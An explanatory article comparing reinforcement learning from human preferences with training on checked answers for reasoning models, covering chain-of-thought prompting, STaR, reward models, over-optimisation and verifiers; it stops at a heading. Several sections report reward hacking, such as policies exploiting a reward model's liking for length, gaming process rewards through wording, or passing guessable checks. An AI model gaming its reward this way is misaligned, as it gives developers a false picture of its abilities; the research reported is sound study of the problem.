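# Reinforcement learning for reasoning models, compared with reinforcement learning from human preferences

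## Language models, chains of thought and reinforcement learning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, sometimes at great length, before it gives an answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks the final answers, and training makes responses with correct answers more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works in much the same way but rewards the responses that people prefer.

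In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally, and defines a reasoning model as one that outputs an intermediate trace working through a task step by step. This definition leaves open whether the trace resembles human thought, and even whether it produces the answer.

### Predicting text and imitating examples

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given any text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this with the longer text as input. What it has already written can therefore influence what it writes next, so if it works out a subtotal halfway through a response, it can use that subtotal later.

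The model learns these probabilities by training on a very large collection of text. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that follows, then adjusts the model's parameters (usually billions of internal numbers) to make that token slightly more probable. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

A base model continues text, so it may follow an exam question with another exam question instead of an answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) note that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions. They first addressed this with supervised fine-tuning, further training in which the model imitates example responses. Contractors working for OpenAI wrote the responses they wanted to see for about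 13,000 prompts. The training procedure then raised the probability of each token in those responses, as in the original training but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts.

### Learning from a score

Supervised fine-tuning needs somebody to write a good response. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score one.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the general setting, in which an agent repeatedly receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward. Training aims for a high total reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so the policy is the model itself. The reward is often a single number for the whole response.

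Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, summarizes the training as a short cycle: sample several answers to several questions, change the parameters in the direction of the correct ones, and repeat on the same questions. Suppose a model solves a problem in two attempts out of ten, without being shown a solution. The update makes the two successful responses more probable, token by token. Perhaps three of the next ten attempts then succeed, so the next update has more successes to reinforce. If the model instead fails every attempt, they all score zero and there is no success to reinforce, however long training continues. This dependence on occasional success is a large part of the later argument over whether such training can add anything new.

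The score can come from a reward model, which is a network trained on people's preferences (RLHF), or from a verifier, which is a program that decides whether the answer is correct (RLVR). Both methods train the model by judging its answers instead of showing it how to produce them. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot perform it themselves, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's. Hard mathematics is somewhat similar, since checking a final number is much easier than writing out how to get there.

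### Chain-of-thought prompting

Before anyone trained a model like o1, researchers found that existing models gave better answers when the prompt was changed. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. Asked how many apples the cafeteria has, the model answered 27 when it responded directly. When it wrote out the steps first, it calculated 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

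The model's parameters were the same in both versions, and only the prompt differed. The ordinary prompt contained a similar question and its answer, and the other added a worked solution before the answer. Wei and colleagues called this intermediate text a chain of thought. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve.

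Chain-of-thought prompting made small models worse. The 8-billion-parameter version of another Google model, LaMDA, fell from 3.2% to 1.6% on GSM8K, and small models wrote fluent chains that made no sense. Problems with a single step gained little or nothing. Wei and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations for the benefit on the largest LaMDA, which scored 6.5% with ordinary prompting and 14.3% with a chain of thought. If the benefit came only from generating more tokens, a row of dots should have helped, but the model scored 6.4% with dots. If the chain only helped the model recall relevant knowledge, it should also have helped when it came after the answer, but the model then scored 6.1%. For these models, at least, the chain had to contain meaningful steps and come before the answer.

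Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that chain-of-thought prompting can work without worked examples. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let it continue, and then appended a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to extract a number. This raised the accuracy of one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. Prompting with eight worked examples still did better, at 48.7% and 93.0%. The added sentence did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions.

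The same sentence raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%, although PaLM, unlike InstructGPT, had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. A good deal of the ability to write useful steps was evidently present after ordinary text prediction. Any claim that reinforcement learning creates reasoning therefore has to show an improvement over what the base model can already do when prompted well.

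### Teaching by worked example

If written steps help a model, it makes sense to train on them. Developers can collect problems with full solutions, written by people or by another model, and fine-tune the model on them. A solution used as an example to imitate is called a supervised reasoning trace. This approach uses existing training methods, and the model should then write steps without any special prompt.

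The first objection was that a large set of good worked solutions is much harder to produce, as Wei and colleagues note, than the plain question-and-answer pairs of ordinary machine learning. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, go further and call it infeasible to build such a set for every interesting problem. Templates can generate worked solutions automatically, but mostly for problems where somebody already knows a general solution.

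The other objection is that imitation limits what a model can learn. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, argues that human traces carry human biases into the model and cap its performance at the level of the examples, because a model that copies human solutions has no occasion to find better, less human ones. The company gives this as its reason for starting one of its training runs without supervised fine-tuning. This objection is weaker than the one about cost, because the same paper describes the harm to exploration as a hypothesis, and a model that imitates thousands of different solvers could in principle outdo most of them. Still, it has some force, because people write solutions for readers, and a tidy solution usually leaves out the wrong turns and the checking that a learner working alone would need.

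### STaR: training on one's own successes

Zelikman and colleagues found a way round the cost in March 2022. Their method, STaR (for "Self-Taught Reasoner"), needs a handful of worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers but no solutions. It runs as a loop:

1. Put the worked examples in the prompt and have the model write a chain of thought and an answer for every question.
2. Throw away every chain that ended in a wrong answer.
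3. Fine-tune the original model on the chains that remain.
4. Go back to the first step with the improved model, until accuracy stops rising.

Questions that the model keeps getting wrong contribute nothing to this loop. For those questions, STaR puts the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and has the model write a chain of thought leading to it. If the chain reaches that answer, STaR adds the chain to the training set without the hint.

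Each round looks like supervised fine-tuning, yet Zelikman and colleagues point out that the loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Write $x_i$ for a question, $y_i$ for its correct answer, and $\hat{r}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ for the chain and the answer that the model $M$ samples. The direction in which to change the parameters, so as to raise the expected number of correct answers $J$, is

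$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p_M(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

The first factor equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so it removes the failures, as the filter does. The second factor is the direction that makes this chain and answer more probable. Because that probability covers the chain and the answer together, a reward based only on the answer also strengthens the reasoning that came before it, good or bad. STaR departs from the formula in some ways. For instance, it takes the model's most likely chain for each question instead of random samples.

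The experiments used GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 60.0% when fine-tuned to answer directly and 72.5% with STaR. A directly fine-tuned GPT-3, about thirty times the size, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, GPT-J scored 5.8% with direct fine-tuning and 10.7% with STaR. The STaR score was still low, probably because GPT-J never produced a usable chain for most of the problems. The final model had trained on only 28.7% of the questions, and hints accounted for half a percentage point of that. With the older GPT-2, the STaR loop failed to start even on simple addition.

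A filter on answers also lets some bad reasoning through. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains from LaMDA that ended in correct GSM8K answers and found one or two (the paper gives both counts) that were correct by luck. In one, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go indoors. The model computed 12 for each group and gave 12 as the number left, which is correct, without subtracting. Such accidents are rare when the answer can be any number, but on a test with five options, guessing succeeds about one time in five. Zelikman and colleagues list this as a limitation they had no solution for.

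Even so, crowdworkers who ranked explanations for the same commonsense questions were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's to those that people had written for an earlier dataset. Zelikman and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard it is to get good explanations from people, rather than as evidence that STaR's explanations are human-level. That difficulty is another argument against supervised traces.

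### From InstructGPT to reasoning modes

Reinforcement learning from human preferences is the older of the two approaches. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used people's comparisons of short video clips to train agents in Atari games and simulated robotics, and taught them new behaviours such as a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-3 in March 2022. After the supervised stage, they trained a reward model on contractors' rankings of responses, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored higher. Contractors preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT's training also used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

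OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits reinforcement learning with teaching the model to use its chain of thought, and reports that accuracy rose both with more of that training and with more time spent on each question. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems. The earlier GPT-4o solved 12% according to the post's main text, but 9.3% according to the table at its end. The post does not give enough detail to reproduce the training. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested thinking of o1 as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick.

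The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, along with its weights and a paper on how it was trained. *Nature* published a version of the paper that September. Lambert counts o1 and R1 as the first successful deployments of RLVR, a term he and his colleagues coined in 2024 for their Tülu 3 models. He lists 26 notable reports on reasoning models from 2025. By July 2026, Raschka was describing reasoning models as a standard part of new releases. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, each with roughly five or six settings for how much reasoning to do. OpenAI has since marked o1 as deprecated.

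Three questions remain about this kind of training. What changes when the reward comes from checking an answer instead of from people's preferences? Why does a model do better when it generates more tokens before answering, and when does this stop helping? What does the training produce? On the third question, DeepSeek reports that reflection and self-checking emerged without anyone teaching them. Large gains on benchmarks may seem to show that the model has acquired new abilities. OpenAI hopes to monitor models by reading their chains of thought, which works only if the written reasoning affects the answer in the way it appears to.

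## Reward learned from human preferences

In RLHF, people judge only a small share of the model's responses, and the reward model scores the rest. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response the policy produces during training, and Christiano and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive to have people supply them all. In their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment.

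### From comparisons to scores

Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, an example that Lambert uses. No program can mark the response right or wrong, because its quality depends on how clear, accurate, complete and helpful it is. But a person can read two responses and choose the better one. Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because the comparisons were much more consistent.

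The next step turns these choices into numbers. A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a single score $r(x,y)$. It is usually a language model itself: Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, removed the final layer, which produces the token probabilities, and trained the network to output one number instead. To connect scores with choices they used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that a person prefers one option to another:

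$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If the first response scores 2.0 and the second 1.0, the formula gives $7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72)$, a 73% chance that a person prefers the first. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same 73%, since only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

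Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people made become more probable under the formula. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the first response and 1.31 if the labeller chose the second. The correction to the score gap is also larger for the less probable choice, in the ratio 73 to 27. After many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at values that reproduce people's choices as closely as the network allows.

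People disagree about which responses are better, which limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some of the labellers predicted 72.4% of those labellers' choices and 69.6% of the choices of labellers held out of training. The models had therefore learned something more general than the habits of a few contractors, though Ouyang and colleagues caution that the models capture the preferences of a specific group, not "human values" at large.

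### Optimising the policy

The policy then goes through the cycle of sampling and updating, with the reward model supplying the scores. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called PPO for the updates. The usual objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how much the policy's probability distribution differs from that of $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this difference is penalized.

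Suppose a response has 100 tokens and training has made each token 10% more probable than it was at the start. The whole response is then about 14,000 times more probable, and the logarithm of that ratio is 9.5. With $\beta$ at 0.04, a value from one of the experiments below, the penalty is 0.38 points of reward.

Each term prevents a different failure. Without the reward, the best policy would be the supervised model itself, which incurs no penalty, so training would not go beyond imitation. The penalty limits how far the policy can drift towards text that scores highly but is unlike anything the labellers compared. The reward model still scores such text, but nobody has checked whether those scores reflect human preferences.

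Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They added a third term to the training objective, which kept training the model to predict ordinary text. This removed much of the decline without making labellers like the responses less.

### Robots, Atari games and InstructGPT

In the 2017 work, Christiano and colleagues ran all the steps at the same time. While the agent acted, contractors compared clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per comparison, and the reward model kept learning from the new comparisons. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents learned a good deal on most of them, but the agent trained on human feedback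 never passed the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. The agent learned the backflip from 900 comparisons, without a hand-written reward formula.

In a control experiment that is important for later work, they collected comparisons only at the start of training and then left the reward model fixed. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. The fixed reward model had captured part of the goal, and the agent maximised that part. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy changes.

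For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. The reward model learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning used another 31,000. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the given text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often (21% against 41%). These differences are larger than the effect of RLHF alone, because InstructGPT had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, which by itself clearly improved on GPT-3 before reinforcement learning added a further gain.

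Ouyang and colleagues note that the cycle can be repeated with new comparisons of the latest policy's responses. In practice, most of their comparisons were of responses from the supervised models, so their method relies more on the KL penalty than the Pong result suggests it should.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model can look accurate on ordinary responses and still be a bad training target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible responses. A language model produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes true quality with a spurious feature that the third response has, so the worst response gets the highest reward. A test on typical output would include almost only the first two responses, which the reward model ranks correctly.

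Optimisation changes which responses are typical. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. If the third response's reward is 0.1 higher than the first's, the third is still about a ninth as likely as the first when $\beta$ is 0.1, but six times as likely when $\beta$ is 0.02. As $\beta$ decreases, average quality falls from its starting value of 0.74 towards 0.4, while average reward keeps rising.

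Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in real language models. Asking people to rate responses throughout many training runs would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels and optimised a policy against each proxy. They then used the gold model to score the policies' responses.

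The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first, reached a peak and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data ($\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient above). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If distances and scores are then expressed relative to the peak, the constants drop out and every curve has the same shape, $u(1 - \log u)$ with $u = d/d^*$:

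| Distance from the starting policy (peak = 1) | Gold score (start = 0, peak = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 2.72 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain comes early. The curve is fairly flat near its peak, which gives some room for error, but at 2.72 times the peak distance the policy is no better than when it started. The formula is unreliable very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

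The fall in true quality means that the proxy's errors must be worse than well-behaved random noise, such as systematic errors that the policy can find and exploit. With well-behaved noise, optimising against the proxy would waste some effort on selecting outputs that it overrates by chance, so true quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would not fall.

Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the maximum gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy (6 billion parameters against 1.2 billion) gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting policy. The KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance. It only stopped the policy from moving as far, much like ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their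 training settings. Their gold scores also came from a reward model, which was probably easier than a person for a proxy of the same family to imitate.

### Longer answers

The preference for long answers is a well-documented systematic error. Researchers had noticed for years that RLHF made responses longer, but mostly treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated how much of RLHF's improvement came from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences. The average response grew from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, a set of questions with long answers rated by people; from 203 to 257 on technical questions from Stack Exchange; and from 59 to 94 on RLCD, a set of synthetic conversations.

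To isolate the effect of length, they sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. If training had improved the responses in other ways, rewards should have risen among responses of similar length. Gains within bins made up 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD, and 53% on Stack Exchange, where responses were already close to the maximum length.

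Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward for approaching a target length. Language models simulating human raters preferred the resulting policy to the supervised model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On RLCD, the length reward did slightly better than the learned one, 64% against 63%. The simulated raters may well have favoured length themselves, but that cannot fully explain the results. Sampling eight responses from the supervised model and keeping the longest produced longer text on WebGPT than the length reward did, yet won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its responses by being more descriptive.

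In the preference data, longer responses won only slightly more often than shorter ones, but the reward models amplified this tendency. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length was 0.72. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data to remove the tendency, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The original reward model had apparently learned little from that data apart from length. Changes to the reinforcement learning stage, such as tripling the KL coefficient, reduced the growth in response length but never brought responses back to their original length.

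Reasoning models also write at length, but according to Lambert, their extra tokens are associated with more correct answers, whereas those in early RLHF brought marginal gains in preference.

### Whether better reward models help

These experiments used small or old models, but later evidence suggests that the problem persists. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the same pattern across training methods and model sizes.

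More preference data does help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. With $M$ for the number of comparisons and $K$ for the KL divergence that the policy may spend, they found that the attainable improvement grows roughly as

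$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The smaller quantity limits the gain. If a policy moves further than the logarithm of the number of comparisons justifies, it gains nothing more and risks over-optimisation. Because of the logarithm, the attainable gain grows slowly with more data. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles $\log M$, which raises the attainable gain by about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues derive this law from a simple model in which a comparison gives no information about responses outside the dataset. Real reward models generalise at least somewhat, so the theory alone would be too pessimistic to rely on. However, the law also closely fitted the experiments with real reward models, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation. The experiments selected or reweighted responses instead of running full reinforcement learning, so the exact rate may not apply to a model like R1.

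Other work tries to make the policy more cautious. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes objectives that penalise responses whose estimated reward is least reliable. This addresses the right problem, because a reward model that fits its comparisons well may still be inaccurate once a policy is optimised against it. However, the approach requires accurate uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar text, where the reward model has the least data.

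### Preference rewards in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model for a leading reasoning model, using 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times, with the order of the responses shuffled because judges can favour whichever comes first. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner, and made sure that winning and losing responses had comparable lengths across the dataset. Since a model made the judgements in place of people, the term "human feedback" applies only loosely.

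The reward model was still exploitable. R1's second reinforcement learning stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. A graph in the paper's supplement shows the helpfulness reward rising during training while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, falls.

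This evidence is weaker than Gao and colleagues' curves because it is a single graph without ratings from people. It shows that programming skill fell as the reward rose, but not whether users would have liked the responses less. DeepSeek still took it seriously enough to use no learned reward models for mathematics and programming, where it could check answers with rules.

### Where preferences work well

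Lambert notes that reasoning models still go through a large amount of RLHF. Much of what people ask for has no correct answer to check against. In a sample of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used, about 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, while about 18% were for classification and question answering, which are common in automatic tests. Labellers preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time to a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on one large collection of such tasks, and 79% of the time to a version fine-tuned on another.

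Preferences also reflect how an answer is written. Labellers found InstructGPT's tone more appropriate for a customer assistant, and said it more often followed requests such as keeping the answer to two paragraphs. Some of its remaining faults were also in how it answered, including long, hedging answers to simple questions.

Deciding whether a model should refuse a risky request also requires a judgement about harm, which can conflict with the aim of being helpful. Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers prioritise helpfulness during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, and left resolving the conflict to future work. DeepSeek trained a separate safety reward model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. The safety model scored R1's whole output, including its reasoning, while the helpfulness model scored only the final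 summary.

Even 400 steps with preference rewards seem to have helped R1. Its largest gains in the last stage of training were on tests of general helpfulness. However, that stage also used rule-based rewards, and the paper does not separate their effects. For writing and other tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek relied mainly on supervised examples that people had annotated, and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

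## Reward from checking the answer

Where a program can test whether an answer is right, RLVR takes its reward from that test. For a question $x$ and a sampled response $y$, a verifier $V$ returns

$$r(x,y) = V(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer in } y \text{ is correct for } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This number replaces the reward model's score. Unlike that score, it has a direct interpretation, because its average over many responses to a question is the model's accuracy on that question, as the verifier measures it.

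Lambert recalls that he and his colleagues first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. "Verifiable" is a broader term, because a programming problem can have many correct solutions, and a test can accept any of them without anyone having written them down beforehand.

### Verifiers at work

One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model can write any amount of working before putting its final answer in a box, using a command from mathematical typesetting. The verifier searches the text for the box, finds 77 and compares it with the stored answer. They match, so the reward is 1, regardless of the working before the box.

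For programs, the verifier runs tests. Suppose the task is to write a function `fib(n)` that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The verifier checks that `fib(0)` returns 0, `fib(1)` returns 1 and `fib(10)` returns 55. A common rule gives a reward of 1 only if every test passes, though some developers give partial credit.

Checking a multiple-choice answer only requires comparing the chosen option with the correct one, but multiple-choice questions are the easiest to get right by luck. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each question when it trained R1. A model guessing at random would get at least one of the 16 right 99% of the time with four options and 88% of the time with eight. There would nearly always be a correct answer for training to reinforce, whether or not any reasoning had led to it.

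A verifier does not need a stored answer if it can compute whether a solution is valid. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) points out that completing a Sudoku can be hard, but checking a filled grid is easy. One of its tasks shows a grid of numbers and asks for the path with the smallest sum from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down. In the paper's four-by-four example, always stepping to the smaller neighbour gives a sum of 25, while the best path gives 24. The verifier computes the 24 with a standard algorithm that works for any such grid.

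He and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write such tasks together with their verifiers. They kept 418 tasks after filtering and generated about 16,000 problems from them. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small public model, on these problems raised its score on BBH, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, from 65.9% to 75.2%. Its score on GSM8K rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, although they added no mathematics data. The relative gain on BBH was 14%, compared with 4% when they trained on model-written solutions without code or verifiers. This is some evidence that a model can learn from checks on problems that its teacher could not reliably solve in words.

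### Compared with preference rewards

| | Human preferences (RLHF) | Checked answers (RLVR) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | A reward model trained on comparisons | A program that consults an answer key or runs tests |
| What it grades | The whole response, including clarity and tone | Usually only the final answer |
| What the policy can exploit | Errors of the reward model, such as a liking for length | Gaps in the check, such as missing tests or guessable options |
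| How long training can run | Until over-optimisation sets in; DeepSeek stopped at 400 steps for R1 | Often thousands of steps; 10,400 for R1-Zero |
| Suitable tasks | Writing, advice, refusals | Mathematics, programming, puzzles, questions with a known answer |

Lambert writes that RLVR makes hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few questions, whereas supervised fine-tuning makes one or two. Some RLVR runs make far fewer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only by reinforcement learning, and counts its 10,400 steps as 1.6 passes over the data. In either case, the policy trains for a long time against a fixed reward, and learned reward models tend to fail under that condition. Lambert says most developers use no reward model on these tasks, because the models they train are robust to over-optimisation there. Later experiments suggest that this robustness depends on the verifier.

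### The rules behind DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* describes two rewards that follow fixed rules. The accuracy reward depends on whether the answer is correct. The format reward depends on whether the model has put its reasoning between opening and closing markers, so that a program or a reader can separate the reasoning from the answer. DeepSeek added the two rewards with equal weight.

He and colleagues multiplied the correctness and format rewards instead, so a badly formatted response scored zero even if its answer was right. Under DeepSeek's sum, a wrong answer in the right format still earns some reward. The choice probably matters most early in training, because once nearly every response has the right format, only correctness separates their scores. For R1 itself, DeepSeek also rewarded the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. In a test on a smaller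 model, this kept the language consistent but slightly lowered programming performance.

The prompts with checkable answers came from four areas:

| Area | Prompts | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | A number, expression or equation against the reference |
| Programming | 17,000 | Whether the code passes its tests |
| Science (STEM) | 22,000 | The chosen option |
| Logic | 15,000 | The chosen option, or a number |

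The paper's text also mentions 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub, which its summary table does not seem to include. The mathematics problems range from regional contests to international olympiads. The science questions are multiple-choice, mostly in chemistry and biology, with four to eight options each. Science questions make up more than a quarter of the 80,000 prompts, so a fair part of R1's training used the kind of check that is easiest to pass by guessing.

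Codeforces and AtCoder, two programming contest sites, do not publish the tests they use to check programs. So for the contest problems behind R1's first supervised examples, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek then used submissions known to be correct to remove invalid tests, and kept the tests that detected errors in submissions known to be wrong.

DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. Its mathematics verifier compares a short answer with a key, but a proof problem usually states the conclusion already, so the whole argument needs checking.

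One way around this is for the model to write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, where a program checks every inference. However, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that Lean certifies only the formal statement. If somebody has translated the problem wrongly, a valid proof of the wrong statement still passes. DeepSeek itself later trained a model to judge ordinary written proofs. Ball (2025) reports in *CAPE*, a company preprint about a different method, that the resulting DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also needed a further check to catch cases where the judge reported faults that did not exist.

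### Rewards for each step

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward scores each step of the solution. The earlier penguin solution skipped the subtraction, but an outcome reward would still give it full credit. A process reward could mark down the missing step. It could also show where a long solution went wrong, whereas an outcome reward gives one number for what may be thousands of tokens.

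Two early experiments supported scoring individual steps. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using GSM8K. Both led to about equally accurate final answers, but getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on steps or a reward model that approximated it. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label individual steps in solutions to harder competition problems. A reward model trained on those labels was better at picking correct solutions out of a large sample than one trained on final answers. But they used it only to choose among finished solutions and did not train a policy against it, which is a much harder test.

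DeepSeek avoided process rewards, which score each step of the reasoning. No simple rule can determine whether a step of informal reasoning is sound, so the scorer has to be a learned network, with the same risk of reward hacking as a preference model. Retraining that network takes a lot of computation and complicates the rest of training. Long chains of thought also contain wrong attempts that the model later abandons, and it isn't obvious that the scorer should punish a mistake that led to the right idea.

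Later work has mostly supported DeepSeek's view. Gupta and Joshi report that when Agrawal and colleagues used a process reward model as the reward for training a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the trained model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31%. In another case they report, rephrasing a policy's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained, so much of the gain came from wording. Agrawal and colleagues avoided the reward hacking by using the process reward model only when every sampled response had failed. An outcome reward provides no learning signal in that situation, so process rewards may still have a useful, limited role.

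The objection applies to learned scorers, and it is much weaker where a program can check the reasoning steps exactly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses decision rules that can run as code, so a program can reward both the decision and the reasons for it. In that setting, rewards on the outcome alone reached their ceiling within a few training steps and gave the model nothing more to learn from. But few tasks come with such rules, and mathematics and programming, as people normally write them, do not.

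### How far "verifiable" holds

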